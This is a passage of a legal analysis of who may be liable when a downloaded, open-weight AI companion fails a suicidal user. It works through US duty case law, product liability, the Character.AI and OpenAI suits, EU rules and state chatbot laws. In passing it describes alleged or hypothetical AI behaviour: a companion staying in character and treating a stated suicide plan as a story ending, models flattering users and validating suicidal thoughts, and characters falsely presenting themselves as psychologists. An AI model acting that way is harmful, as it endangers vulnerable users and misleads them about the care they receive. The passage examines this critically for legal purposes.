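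In a footnote, the court left room for claims against unlicensed counsellors who "hold themselves out as professionals". Justice Kaufman, in a separate opinion, thought this church had done that. Several of its counsellors had testified that they could treat depression and schizophrenia, and about half the people they counselled came from outside the congregation. Kaufman would have recognised a minimal duty to advise Nally to seek medical care. He agreed with the result only because the parents had not shown that the pastors breached such a duty or caused the death.

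### Schools and universities

The Supreme Court of Maryland's *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991) reached the opposite result in a claim against school counsellors. Nicole Eisel, 13, told friends that she intended to kill herself. According to her father, some of them told a counsellor at her school, who told Nicole's own counsellor. Both counsellors asked Nicole about it, but she denied it and they did not tell her parents. She died within days, away from school and on a school holiday, in an apparent pact with another girl.

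The court held that school counsellors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide when they have notice of a young pupil's intent. It agreed with Nicole's father that a phone call to him would have been enough. He had authority over her that the counsellors lacked, and could have used it if he had known. Her denial did not remove this duty, because teenagers are more likely to confide in friends than in school staff. The counsellors could not rely on confidentiality, since the school's written policy waived it when a pupil was suicidal. The judges thought even a fairly remote chance of a child's death outweighed the burden of a phone call.

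Nicole's age and a state law on youth suicide prevention heavily influenced the decision. The judges distinguished earlier cases in which courts had found that a prisoner's lawyer and an apartment manager had no duty to prevent a suicide. They decided only that the counsellors could owe a duty. The two sides still disagreed about whether Nicole's friends had told the counsellors anything.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018) concerned an adult, Han Duy Nguyen, a 25-year-old graduate student who lived off campus and died in 2009. Two years earlier he had told an assistant dean about frequent suicidal thoughts and two past suicide attempts, both from his undergraduate years at another university, but said he had no specific plan. He refused treatment at MIT and saw at least nine private clinicians instead. His professors knew about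 his insomnia and his trouble with exams.

The court held that a university must take reasonable measures if it actually knows that a student has attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before enrolling, or has stated a plan or intention to attempt it. Knowing about suicidal thoughts is not enough, because so many students have them. The judges cited a survey of more than 63,000 students in which 10.3 per cent had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. Once the duty arises, the university should follow its suicide-prevention protocol. If it has none, staff should help the student get clinical care and, if the student refuses, tell the student's emergency contact. In an emergency, they should call the police or an ambulance.

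MIT won because nobody there had the required knowledge. The judges wanted to respect the privacy of adult students and did not expect staff without clinical training to detect intentions that a student had not expressed. In the *Decision and Order on the Motion for Summary Judgment of the Defendants* (2023), a trial judge later applied the rule to the death of a Harvard undergraduate and found that the university and two administrators had met their duty.

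### How knowledge, custody and role combine

| Who might owe a duty | Did they owe one? | What they knew | What control they had | What would discharge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospitals in earlier California cases | Yes | The patient was likely to attempt suicide | Custody on a ward | Reasonable precautions on the ward |
| Psychiatrist in *Bellah* | Yes, to give competent care, but not to warn the parents | He had noted the risk | Treatment without custody | Care that met the profession's standard |
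| Pastors in *Nally* | No | A recent attempt and regret at surviving it | None over his surroundings | Not applicable |
| School counsellors in *Eisel* | Yes, if they had notice | Friends' reports of her intent, according to her father | A school's authority over a pupil, but not outside school | A telephone call to her father |
| University in *Nguyen* | Not on these facts | Old attempts and suicidal thoughts, but no stated plan | Little, over an adult living off campus | Its own protocol, or help to get care and then a call to the emergency contact |

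Courts are more likely to find a duty when the defendant knew more, had custody of the person or held a professional role. Knowledge is rarely enough by itself. The pastors knew that Nally had attempted suicide only weeks earlier. University staff who knew this about a student would have had a duty under *Nguyen*, but the pastors were not liable because of their role and their lack of control. Defendants with less control also have to do less. A hospital has to keep its patient safe on the ward, while a school counsellor may only have to make a phone call.

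Martin has stated an intention, a plan and a day. If he had been a student at a Massachusetts university and had told a member of staff this, the university would have had to act. None of the people who made his companion heard it, so a family that relies on these cases has to base its argument on what kind of thing the companion is.

### Therapist, pastor, friend or book

A self-help book is the closest match to how the companion reached Martin. Both are finished works that strangers copy, and their creators never meet the people who use them. Nobody expects a self-help author to notice that a particular reader is getting worse. The comparison fails when Martin types that he has a plan, because the companion, unlike a book, replies to what he has just written, and that reply could help him or make things worse.

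Martin would probably call the character a friend. Friends have no legal duty to prevent a suicide, however close they are, and companion makers might argue that an imitation friend should owe no more than a real one. But the main reason for exempting friends is a reluctance to force private people to become rescuers, which hardly applies to a business that sells imitation friendship. A real friend, unlike the character, could also visit Martin or phone his sister.

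A user's friendship with the companion may even count against its makers, because one factor in *Nguyen* is whether someone's reliance on the defendant kept other people from helping. If Martin confides in the character every evening instead of ringing his sister, his family could argue that this reliance kept her from helping. They would struggle to prove it, since he might not have rung her anyway.

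The pastors in *Nally* make a better comparison for the volunteers. They too offered free, unlicensed support to people whose surroundings they did not control. The court's worry about stifling voluntary help applies to the volunteers, who might withdraw their program if they feared a lawsuit. It applies much less to a company that charges a subscription, because the court stressed that the counselling was "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial". The court was also reluctant to set standards for religious advice, a concern with no obvious equivalent for software. *Nally* is about failing to prevent a suicide, and the court accepted that someone whose outrageous conduct was a substantial factor in a suicide could be liable. The comparison therefore gives less protection to the makers of a companion that encouraged a user's suicide.

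The therapist comparison is weak for most companions, because nobody assesses the user or agrees to treat him. It becomes much stronger if somebody presents the companion as a therapist. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that claims expertise in "empathy" and "active listening". Someone who believes this may stop looking for a real psychologist. Negligence law generally holds people who claim a profession's skill to that profession's standard, and the footnote in *Nally* leaves room for applying that rule here. Kaufman relied on the church's publications and its counsellors' claims about their competence. For a companion, the equivalent evidence would be its name, its listing on a hub and its opening message.

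*Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (Ruttenberg, 2026) reports that the state has sued over psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. A private lawsuit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Both suits concern practice without a licence. A family would still have to show that the user reasonably took the character's presentation as a professional seriously, which may be hard if "Psychologist" appears in a menu with fictional characters such as a pirate and a vampire. People in distress might still believe it, and a maker who expects them to use the character could foresee that.

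### State limits on AI therapy

Several states now restrict the therapist label directly. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Five of the seven passed their laws in 2026, and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that the bans rest largely on the states' power to license mental health professionals.

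Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through "Internet-based artificial intelligence". The Act gives those words only as an example of a wider prohibition, so running offline does not by itself exempt a companion. It is less clear whether a volunteer who uploads a file is providing a service. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

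The Act's exemptions cover much the same figures as the comparison above: religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. But religious counselling has to come from clergy or other religious leaders, and peer support from people who have lived with a mental health condition or recovered from substance use. A program is neither, so to qualify for an exemption, a companion's makers would probably have to argue that it is self-help material. They could also argue that companionship isn't therapy. That may be hard, because the Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and many companion makers advertise something close to improving it.

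Tennessee's law focuses on how AI is presented. Sheppard Mullin's *Tennessee Joins States Regulating Use of AI in Mental Health* explains that AI developers and deployers may not advertise or represent it as a qualified mental health professional, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. A volunteer who wrote a "licensed psychologist" character could break this rule without learning who used the character.

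Neither law creates a duty to prevent a user's suicide, and the Illinois penalties go to the state. A family might still cite a violation as evidence of carelessness. They would have to connect the false label to the death, for example by showing that the user stopped looking for a human therapist because of the label.

### Who would owe a therapist's care, and what it could involve

A person who claims professional skill is bound by that claim. If the volunteers had called Martin's character a clinical psychologist, a court could hold them to something like a psychologist's standard. The company that trained the base model made no such claim, and neither did the fine-tuner, who advertised a model for romantic and dramatic role-play. A hub that promoted the character in a "therapy" category might share the responsibility. If Martin had written the description himself, nobody else would have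 presented the companion to him as a therapist. The case is harder if the model claimed a licence mid-conversation without being instructed to. The family would then have to argue that the fine-tuner or the volunteers should have found this in testing and stopped it.

The volunteers offered Martin a character to talk to in the evenings and did not mention treatment, so the comparison with a therapist does very little to help his family's case.

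Suppose, though, that they had presented it as a psychologist. The program can't telephone Martin's sister, as the counsellors could have telephoned Nicole Eisel's father, and it can't alert an emergency contact. But the psychiatrist in *Bellah* owed his patient competent care even though he had no duty to tell the family, so the program's inability to contact others is less of an excuse than it may seem. Much of that care takes place in conversation. A competent therapist would drop any role-play, ask Martin directly whether he intends to act and when, and urge him to ring his sister or a crisis line while they are still talking. The therapist would also help him write a safety plan. If Martin then said he hadn't meant it, a careful therapist would not simply change the subject, for the same reason that Nicole's denial did not settle the matter in *Eisel*. A program can do all of this in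 text, and Martin can make the call from the phone on his desk.

The program can't see Martin, arrange a hospital bed or ask a colleague for a second opinion, as an outpatient psychiatrist can. A human therapist without these options would probably be careless to accept a suicidal patient, and a court might say the same of volunteers who offered their program as a psychologist. The volunteers could avoid that criticism by not calling the program a psychologist. If they kept the title, they would have to write the crisis responses themselves, or choose and test a model that produces them, before anyone downloaded the program.

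## Whether releasing a model creates a duty to build it with care

The volunteers could do all of that work without reading anything Martin typed, so a claim about how they built the companion avoids the problems that defeat a claim that they should have intervened. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) starts from the general American rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes reasonable care to the people it might injure, and applies it to a developer who releases a model without adequate testing. Courts sometimes make exceptions for policy reasons, but under this rule the family doesn't have to prove a special relationship, and it doesn't matter that the conversation never left Martin's computer.

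### Defective design, missing warnings and careless work

A family can sue under product liability, negligence or, in many states, both. Product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute a defective product. A product has a design defect if every copy is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if the maker fails to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. A claim of negligent design depends on whether a reasonably careful developer would have built, tested and released the product this way. Lawyers call product liability "strict" because in principle the family needn't prove carelessness, but Ramakrishnan points out that the usual tests for design and warnings come close to negligence.

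California's standard jury instruction on design sets out a risk-utility test. The family must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the user was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how grave the harm could be, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and the cost and disadvantages of that safer design. This resembles Learned Hand's comparison, except that the defendant carries the burden of proof.

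Suppose that when Martin typed his plan, the character stayed in role and treated it as the sad ending of a love story. His family would say that the fine-tuner could have included crisis conversations in the training data, and that the volunteers could have made the program drop the character and show a helpline. Both changes look feasible and cheap. But people who use the program to write dark fiction would have scenes interrupted that have nothing to do with their own lives. A jury might accept that as a reason to keep the interruption short, but it is hard to see a benefit in having no crisis response.

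The defendants' best argument is probably that very few users will ever be in Martin's position. But a design choice applies to every copy. If 20,000 people used the program and one in a thousand told it about a suicide plan in a given year (both numbers are invented), that conversation would happen 20 times a year, while the volunteers would have to make the fix only once.

California also lets a family argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The defendants would reply that Martin chose a model that refuses less. That seems a weak reply to this claim, because someone can want a character to swear or write a fight scene without expecting it to go along with a suicide plan.

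The word "design" doesn't fit a neural network well, though. Ramakrishnan notes that developers discover a model's weights through automated trial and error. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses certain words over others, which may make it hard for a family to identify a safer alternative. This should be easier with a character card, because somebody wrote its instructions, much like the system prompt that Ramakrishnan accepts as part of a model's design. With the base model's weights, the more natural complaint is that the developer didn't test them enough, and a jury would decide that question directly in a negligence claim.

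A Georgia court's 2025 ruling in a defamation suit against OpenAI suggests what reasonable care might look like. ChatGPT had falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the judge found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care because it had worked hard to reduce such errors and had repeatedly warned users about them. She refused to hold the company liable merely for running a system that could make mistakes. Martin's fine-tuner did no crisis testing and so could not rely on this reasoning.

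Warnings may also do less for a suicidal user than for someone checking facts. A person who knows that a chatbot invents things can check its claims elsewhere. Martin might have read on the download page that nobody had tested the model for crises, and five months later that warning might have made no difference to him. Courts often presume, however, that a user would have followed a proper warning, because this is hard to prove either way. That presumption would help his family's case.

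### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a hosted companion service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so she made no finding about what caused Setzer's death.

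Character.AI argued that it provided a service and that product liability does not cover what its motion, quoted by George Mason University, called "intangible content and ideas". Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims because, as National Law Review explains, they concerned specific design features. A complaint that a companion app lacked a safeguard fits that reasoning much better than a complaint that a character expressed a dangerous idea.

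The company also relied on the First Amendment, comparing the case to suits over music, films, television and video games that courts had dismissed. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In a passage quoted by Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." Transparency Coalition's *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* notes that she found only that the defence was not clear enough to end the case, and did not decide that the output was not speech.

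Another court could easily see this differently. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which Ramakrishnan cites, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for dangerous mistakes in an encyclopaedia of mushrooms, partly because of the First Amendment. Someone who releases an open-weight model resembles that publisher in that both hand over a finished work and never meet the person who uses it. The resemblance is weaker for the words themselves, because the publisher could have checked every sentence before printing, while the reply Martin received did not exist until he typed his message.

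Garcia's claims against Google are the closest any court has come to considering the position of a base developer. She alleged that the founders developed the underlying technology while working at Google, which then helped their new company with money, staff and computing. Google denied any part in designing the app. Conway let Garcia pursue product liability claims against Google, including the theory that it had supplied a component. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, says Conway also found sufficient allegations that Google gave significant assistance and actually knew of the dangers. Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

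The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not publish the terms. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, describes the settlement as part of a wave of suits modelled on those against social media companies. Because of the settlement, no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her order does not bind other judges, but lawyers on both sides now start from it.

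### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

The next important ruling may come from California, where Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court brought together twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, on 3 February (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). He paused them all until a judge was in place to manage them, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. Courts usually decide whether a defendant owed a duty when they rule on such challenges. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expected to join the group, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15. As of early December there was no reported ruling on duty in the coordinated cases.

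A federal suit also concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI asked the judge to wait for a related state case. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that he refused in April because the state case concerns the killing and the federal case concerns the suicide. He did not rule on duty either.

OpenAI's filings in California describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", which suggests that OpenAI will argue, as Character.AI did, that strict liability doesn't apply because its chatbot isn't a product. The argument has some support in California, where the judge in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them proceed. A similar ruling would end the families' strict liability claims against OpenAI and leave their negligence claims in place. The makers of Martin's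 companion would find this argument much harder to make, because they gave him files to keep and run himself and have provided no service since.

In their petition for coordination, the families allege that five features of ChatGPT made users dependent on it. Martin's companion has most of these features, but different people chose them.

| Feature alleged in ChatGPT | Does Martin's companion have it? | Who chose it? |
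|---|---|---|
| Memory that stores personal details | Yes, if the program feeds saved conversations back to the model | The volunteers |
| Human-like mannerisms | Yes | The volunteers, in the character description, and the fine-tuner, in the choice of dialogue |
| Flattery and agreement | Probably | The base developer, and the fine-tuner who trained the model to refuse less |
| Pressure to keep talking | Possibly, if the romantic dialogue taught it | The fine-tuner, who earns nothing from longer conversations |
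| Availability at any hour | Yes | Nobody in particular, since the model runs on his own computer |

One of the negligence claims would not apply to anyone in Martin's case. In that claim, the parents of Zane Shamblin allege that OpenAI collected extensive data about their son's suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate them, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

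### When the supplier of a part answers for the whole

Because several people made Martin's companion, the company that trained the base model will probably say that it supplied only a part. Under product liability law, the maker of an ordinary steel spring isn't liable merely because a toy company puts the spring in a badly designed toy. The spring maker may not know about the toy and can't inspect every product that contains its springs, while the toy company can test the finished design.

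Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of product liability, a summary of the law that many courts follow, the supplier of a part is still liable if the part was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product and the integration made the product defective. The Supreme Court of California adopted a similar approach in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), a case about asbestos used with pumps and valves on warships. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination.

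Garcia tried to show participation through allegations about Google's money, staff and computing. A base developer that only posts its weights is in a much better position, because it usually doesn't know which companions people will make from them. It would lose that advantage if its engineers helped a companion company tune the model for romantic role-play.

Martin's family would therefore have to argue that the base model was itself defective, and that depends on what fine-tuning changed. If the original model also slipped into treating suicide as part of the story after a long role-play, the company released it with the defect. If the original would have urged Martin to get help, the company can say that the model was sound until somebody altered it. The family might answer that the company should have expected the alteration, since removing refusals is a common reason for fine-tuning,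 and should have made its safety training harder to undo. But in a footnote about defamation, Ramakrishnan finds it "much less clear" that a developer should pay when someone else has removed its safeguards, because such claims might make open development unaffordable.

The comparison with a spring is also slightly too favorable to the base developer. A spring maker can say it never thought about toys, but role-play is one of the best-known uses of open models. The model also writes the words the user reads, which makes it an unusually important component.

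California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" plainly covers a fine-tuner. Martin's fine-tuner could not argue that the model produced its reply autonomously, but could still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame the base developer. The statute creates no new duty, and it applies less clearly to a hub that only hosts the file.

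### What giving a model away does to the claim

Product liability covers commercial sale and distribution, and much of Martin's companion was free. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a teenager downloads an open model that induces the teenager to self-harm because the developer had not tested it adequately for that tendency. Product liability arguably applies if the developer gave the model away for commercial advantage, for example to increase demand for something else it sells. Without a commercial motive, it "almost certainly" does not apply, and the family has to rely on negligence.

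On this reading, the company that trained Martin's base model could face claims for both negligence and product liability, while the fine-tuner and the volunteers could face only negligence claims. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be a mistake to extend product liability to the fine-tuner and the volunteers, because it makes everyone in a product's chain of distribution liable for its defects, however careful they were. A hobbyist who built a free app on someone else's model would then be liable for the model's dangerous replies to suicidal users, even if the fault lay entirely in the original model. Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that the original developer should pay in that case, but far less plausible that the hobbyist should.

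He prefers negligence partly because a developer who gives a model away receives little of the good it does. A rule that made the developer pay for all the harm would therefore discourage releases that are worthwhile overall. Under negligence, a court can count the benefits to everyone when it decides whether a release was reasonable.

The drawback is that the family must prove both that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, for instance because further testing would have led the developer to fix or withhold the model. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, thinks causation will be difficult to prove with systems so opaque, and argues for strict liability instead. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless and the harm is the kind that made the conduct careless. He also proposes a "malfunction" rule.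 If a model behaves in a way that would be a serious wrong or a crime in a person, the family should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Encouraging a suicide is a crime in many places, so the rule would probably cover a companion that did this. Courts have not yet adopted the rule for AI.

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that negligence liability leaves a company that fears lawsuits with some reason to test less and release openly. Testing creates records that a plaintiff's lawyer can use to show that the company knew of the danger. Open release leaves the company without logs, so victims may struggle to show which model was involved. Martin's family would be better able than most to show this, because his program saved the conversation. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make these incentives worse, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check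 that developers investigate the risks before release.

### Should free releases have a shield?

The volunteers could make a good case for complete protection from liability. They earn nothing from the program, but one lawsuit could cost them their savings. They have no income from it to pay for insurance and no way of knowing who uses their work. Many would stop if they faced claims like this, and even a small risk of liability could drive out the most conscientious first. Their users would then move to programs by people who are harder to find and perhaps less careful.

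Policymakers have often accepted arguments of this kind for ordinary software. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) quotes the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which says that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component in a commercial product. The company that sells the finished product is meant to check its components. That is sensible when a bank buys software from a company that has used free code, but it doesn't help Martin's family, because nobody sold him a finished product. If all free releases were protected from liability, the family could sue only the base developer, which may have trained its model properly before somebody else undid that training.

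In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) rejects the idea that releasing a model openly brings immunity from liability, comparing donated code with donated food and blood. Under the common law, a person who supplies tainted food is just as liable if they gave it away. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. A 1996 federal law, for example, protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. Choi traces the idea that openness brings immunity to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected hospitals and other charities from suits by people they had carelessly injured. Most American courts abandoned it during the twentieth century. Choi accepts that free releases do a great deal of good, but does not think this excuses anyone from taking care.

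The comparison with donated food is useful but inexact. Tainted food can make anyone ill, and a donor can often check it with a thermometer or a date stamp. A companion may suit thousands of people and fail one of them on one night, and there is no agreed test for that. These differences make it harder to say what care a volunteer owes, but they don't show that a volunteer owes none.

Open-source licences commonly offer software "as is" and disclaim all liability. Choi explains that since the mid-1990s American courts have mostly let such contracts govern software failures, especially those that cause only financial loss. That approach does not extend readily to a death, and a disclaimer in a file that Martin may never have opened gives the fine-tuner weak protection.

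In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) goes further than Choi and would hold open and closed models to the same standards, with one narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. Atkinson, a former lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which releases open models, argues that there is little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones. His legal argument mainly concerns copyright, privacy and licences, where the alleged wrong lies in how a developer collects or shares data, so it offers less guidance on injuries that depend on what someone else later does with the model. The safe harbour would not protect the maker of a fine-tune for romantic role-play, because the fine-tune would not be research.

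Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should be responsible for the decisions it controls. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release, distributors for showing where files come from and keeping them intact, product builders for how they deploy the model, and users for deliberate misuse. He would let a government block a release only if the model made mass-casualty or similar harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He expressly excludes ordinary product failures, so the possibility that some people might use a model as a companion would not justify banning it under his test.

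Buytaert's principle suits a chain in which each maker changes something. It would hold the base developer responsible for how the original model answered a suicidal user, and the fine-tuner for whether that answer survived. But if responsibility simply followed control, most of it would fall on Martin, who has the most control over the downloaded companion, and a man in crisis should not have to make it safe. Buytaert mostly avoids this by making users responsible only for deliberate misuse, since confiding in a companion is its intended use. The makers' responsibility therefore has to rest on the control they had before release.

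Choi's history of food donation suggests a reasonable compromise, which is to protect unpaid contributors unless they are grossly negligent and hold companies to ordinary care. A fine-tuner who saw the model go along with a suicide plan and uploaded it without comment would be liable. One who tried several crisis conversations, fixed what went wrong and published the results would face little risk of liability. Martin's fine-tuner, who never checked how the model handled a crisis, would probably not be liable, which is a real loss for Martin's family. But this seems better than a rule that drives away volunteers willing to run the tests.

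### The European Union's new directive

The European Union limits product liability to commercial activity. Its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly applies no-fault liability to software, so developers cannot avoid it by arguing that software is not a product, as Character.AI tried unsuccessfully to do in Florida. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut that presumption.

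The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The stated reason, which Choi quotes from the preamble, is to avoid hampering innovation or research. Martin's volunteers and a hobbyist who fine-tunes for fun would almost certainly be exempt. A large company might not be, because the directive treats even unpaid supply as commercial if it is part of a business. It is also unclear whether every open-weight model counts as open-source software, because some licences restrict how people may use the model, while the preamble describes software that anyone can freely use, modify and share.

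A company that builds a free component into a commercial product is liable if the component makes the product defective, but the volunteer who wrote the component is not. A business that made the component can be liable too. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as its manufacturer. A business that sold a companion fine-tuned from an open model therefore could not shift all liability to the base developer. The base developer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model.

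The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user who survived a crisis but developed a diagnosable illness because of a defective companion could claim for that illness. In many places, a negligence claim for it would be difficult without a physical injury.

If Martin lived in Germany, the new rules would do little for his family, because he installed his companion before they took effect. They would probably do little about a later version from the same makers either, since neither the fine-tuner nor the volunteers run a business. The family could use the directive only against the company that trained the base model, and only if the company's free release was commercial and the defect was already in the base model. Claims against anyone else would have to rely on national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

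## Whom the companion-chatbot laws reach

In a negligence case, a jury decides after a death what a careful maker would have done. Several American states have listed some of the steps in advance, as legal duties of the "operator" of a companion chatbot. The laws of California, Oregon and Washington do not mention open-weight models or software that runs on the user's own device, so whether they bind any of the people who made Martin's companion depends on general words such as "platform" and "makes available".

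### California's definitions

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, relies on three definitions. A companion chatbot is an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A companion chatbot platform is "a platform that allows a user to engage with companion chatbots". An operator is a person who makes such a platform available to a user in the state.

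Suppose Martin lives in California. The character he has talked to most evenings for five months easily meets the first definition. That definition depends on what the system can do, so it doesn't matter that the volunteers never advertised emotional support. The law exempts video-game characters, but only if they talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health or self-harm.

The volunteers are the most likely to count as operators. Their program lets Martin talk to the character, they offer it to anyone, and the law has no exception for small or unpaid makers. Their best defence is that "platform" often means an online service that a company keeps running. Parts of the statute fit that reading. An operator must "prevent a companion chatbot on its companion chatbot platform from engaging with users" unless it maintains a suicide protocol, and the volunteers can't prevent a copy on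 Martin's disk from engaging with him. Operators must also post a warning about minors on the application or browser through which people reach the platform, which suggests that the platform is separate from the app. A court could still rule either way, because a judge might doubt that legislators worried about suicidal users meant to exempt a companion because it runs at home.

The base developer, the fine-tuner and the hub have a much easier defence, because they only released or hosted model files and gave Martin no place to chat. Any of them would be an operator if it also let visitors talk to a companion on its own servers. Martin starts the companion himself, but the statute distinguishes the operator from the user, and treating him as both would require him to refer himself to a hotline.

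### Which duties work offline

If the volunteers are operators, they can carry out the most important duty without an internet connection. SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, including a notice that refers suicidal users to a hotline or crisis text line. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that operators may need to monitor prompts and replies in real time. A small classifier on Martin's computer could do that and display a stored crisis number. The law also requires operators to publish the details of the protocol, which the volunteers could do on their project's website.

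From July 2027, every operator must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it issued a crisis referral in the previous calendar year. The volunteers would not know this number. Because the report may not include personal information, the program could keep only a count and ask the user's permission to send it, but people who choose an offline companion for privacy would often refuse. The statute makes no provision for reporting that the number is unknown.

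Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If Martin survived, he could claim the minimum without proving the size of his loss, but he would have to show that the missing notice had injured him. A missing annual report would be very unlikely to have injured him. The statute also leaves open how to count violations. If each conversation without a notice is a separate violation, the damages could be much larger.

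For a bereaved family, the statute may be more useful as support for a negligence claim. SB 243 preserves duties under other laws, so complying with it does not rule out such a claim. If someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect, a court can presume carelessness under California's Evidence Code. That presumption would spare Martin's family much of the argument about what reasonable volunteers would have done, but they would still have to prove causation.

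### New York, Oregon and Washington

New York's law took effect in November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an operator may not "operate for or provide" an AI companion unless it "contains a protocol" for detecting suicidal expressions and referring the user to crisis services. This wording fits Martin's setup better than California's does, because a group that hands over a finished program provides it, and a downloaded program can contain a protocol. In *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, Manatt also reads the law as covering both the developer and whoever provides the companion.

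The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that New York's definition of a companion, unlike California's, refers to retaining a user's history and starting unsolicited exchanges. That makes it a little narrower, and a program that forgot every conversation when Martin closed the window might fall outside it. Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards* reports that New York's Attorney General can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, enough to ruin a group of volunteers.

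Oregon's wording is the clearest about downloaded software. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, defines a platform as a "website, application or other combination of software and hardware" that allows interaction with a companion. A chat program on a gaming computer is plainly an application. To qualify, though, the companion itself must retain information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A character that only answered what Martin typed would not qualify, but one that began an evening by asking whether he was still lonely probably would.

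Oregon also requires the protocol to provide for a further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. The program would have to record, at least within the conversation, that it had already given the phone number. Like California, Oregon requires a yearly count of referrals and allows claims of at least $1,000 per violation.

As introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* defined an operator as anyone who "makes available, develops, or controls access to" a companion. The version legislators passed, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), omits "develops". Courts sometimes treat such a deletion as evidence of what lawmakers intended, which would help a company that supplied a model privately to an app maker. It would help an open-weight developer less, because publishing the weights for anyone to download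 is a way of making something available.

The dispute would then be whether model weights alone count as a companion. Washington's definition requires a natural-language interface and the ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A model file does nothing until a program loads it, and Martin's program supplies both the chat window and any memory of earlier conversations. The base developer should probably win on this argument. The fine-tuner could make the same argument but would be less sympathetic, having trained the model specifically to stay in character.

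From January 2027, Washington operators must publish their protocols and the previous year's referral count, which the volunteers again couldn't supply. The state enforces the law through its consumer protection act. The law defines a "user" as someone who interacts with the companion for personal use and is not an operator or developer, which could oddly exclude some hobbyists. If Martin had written his own character card, the volunteers might argue that he was a developer and that the law didn't protect him.

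### Other states

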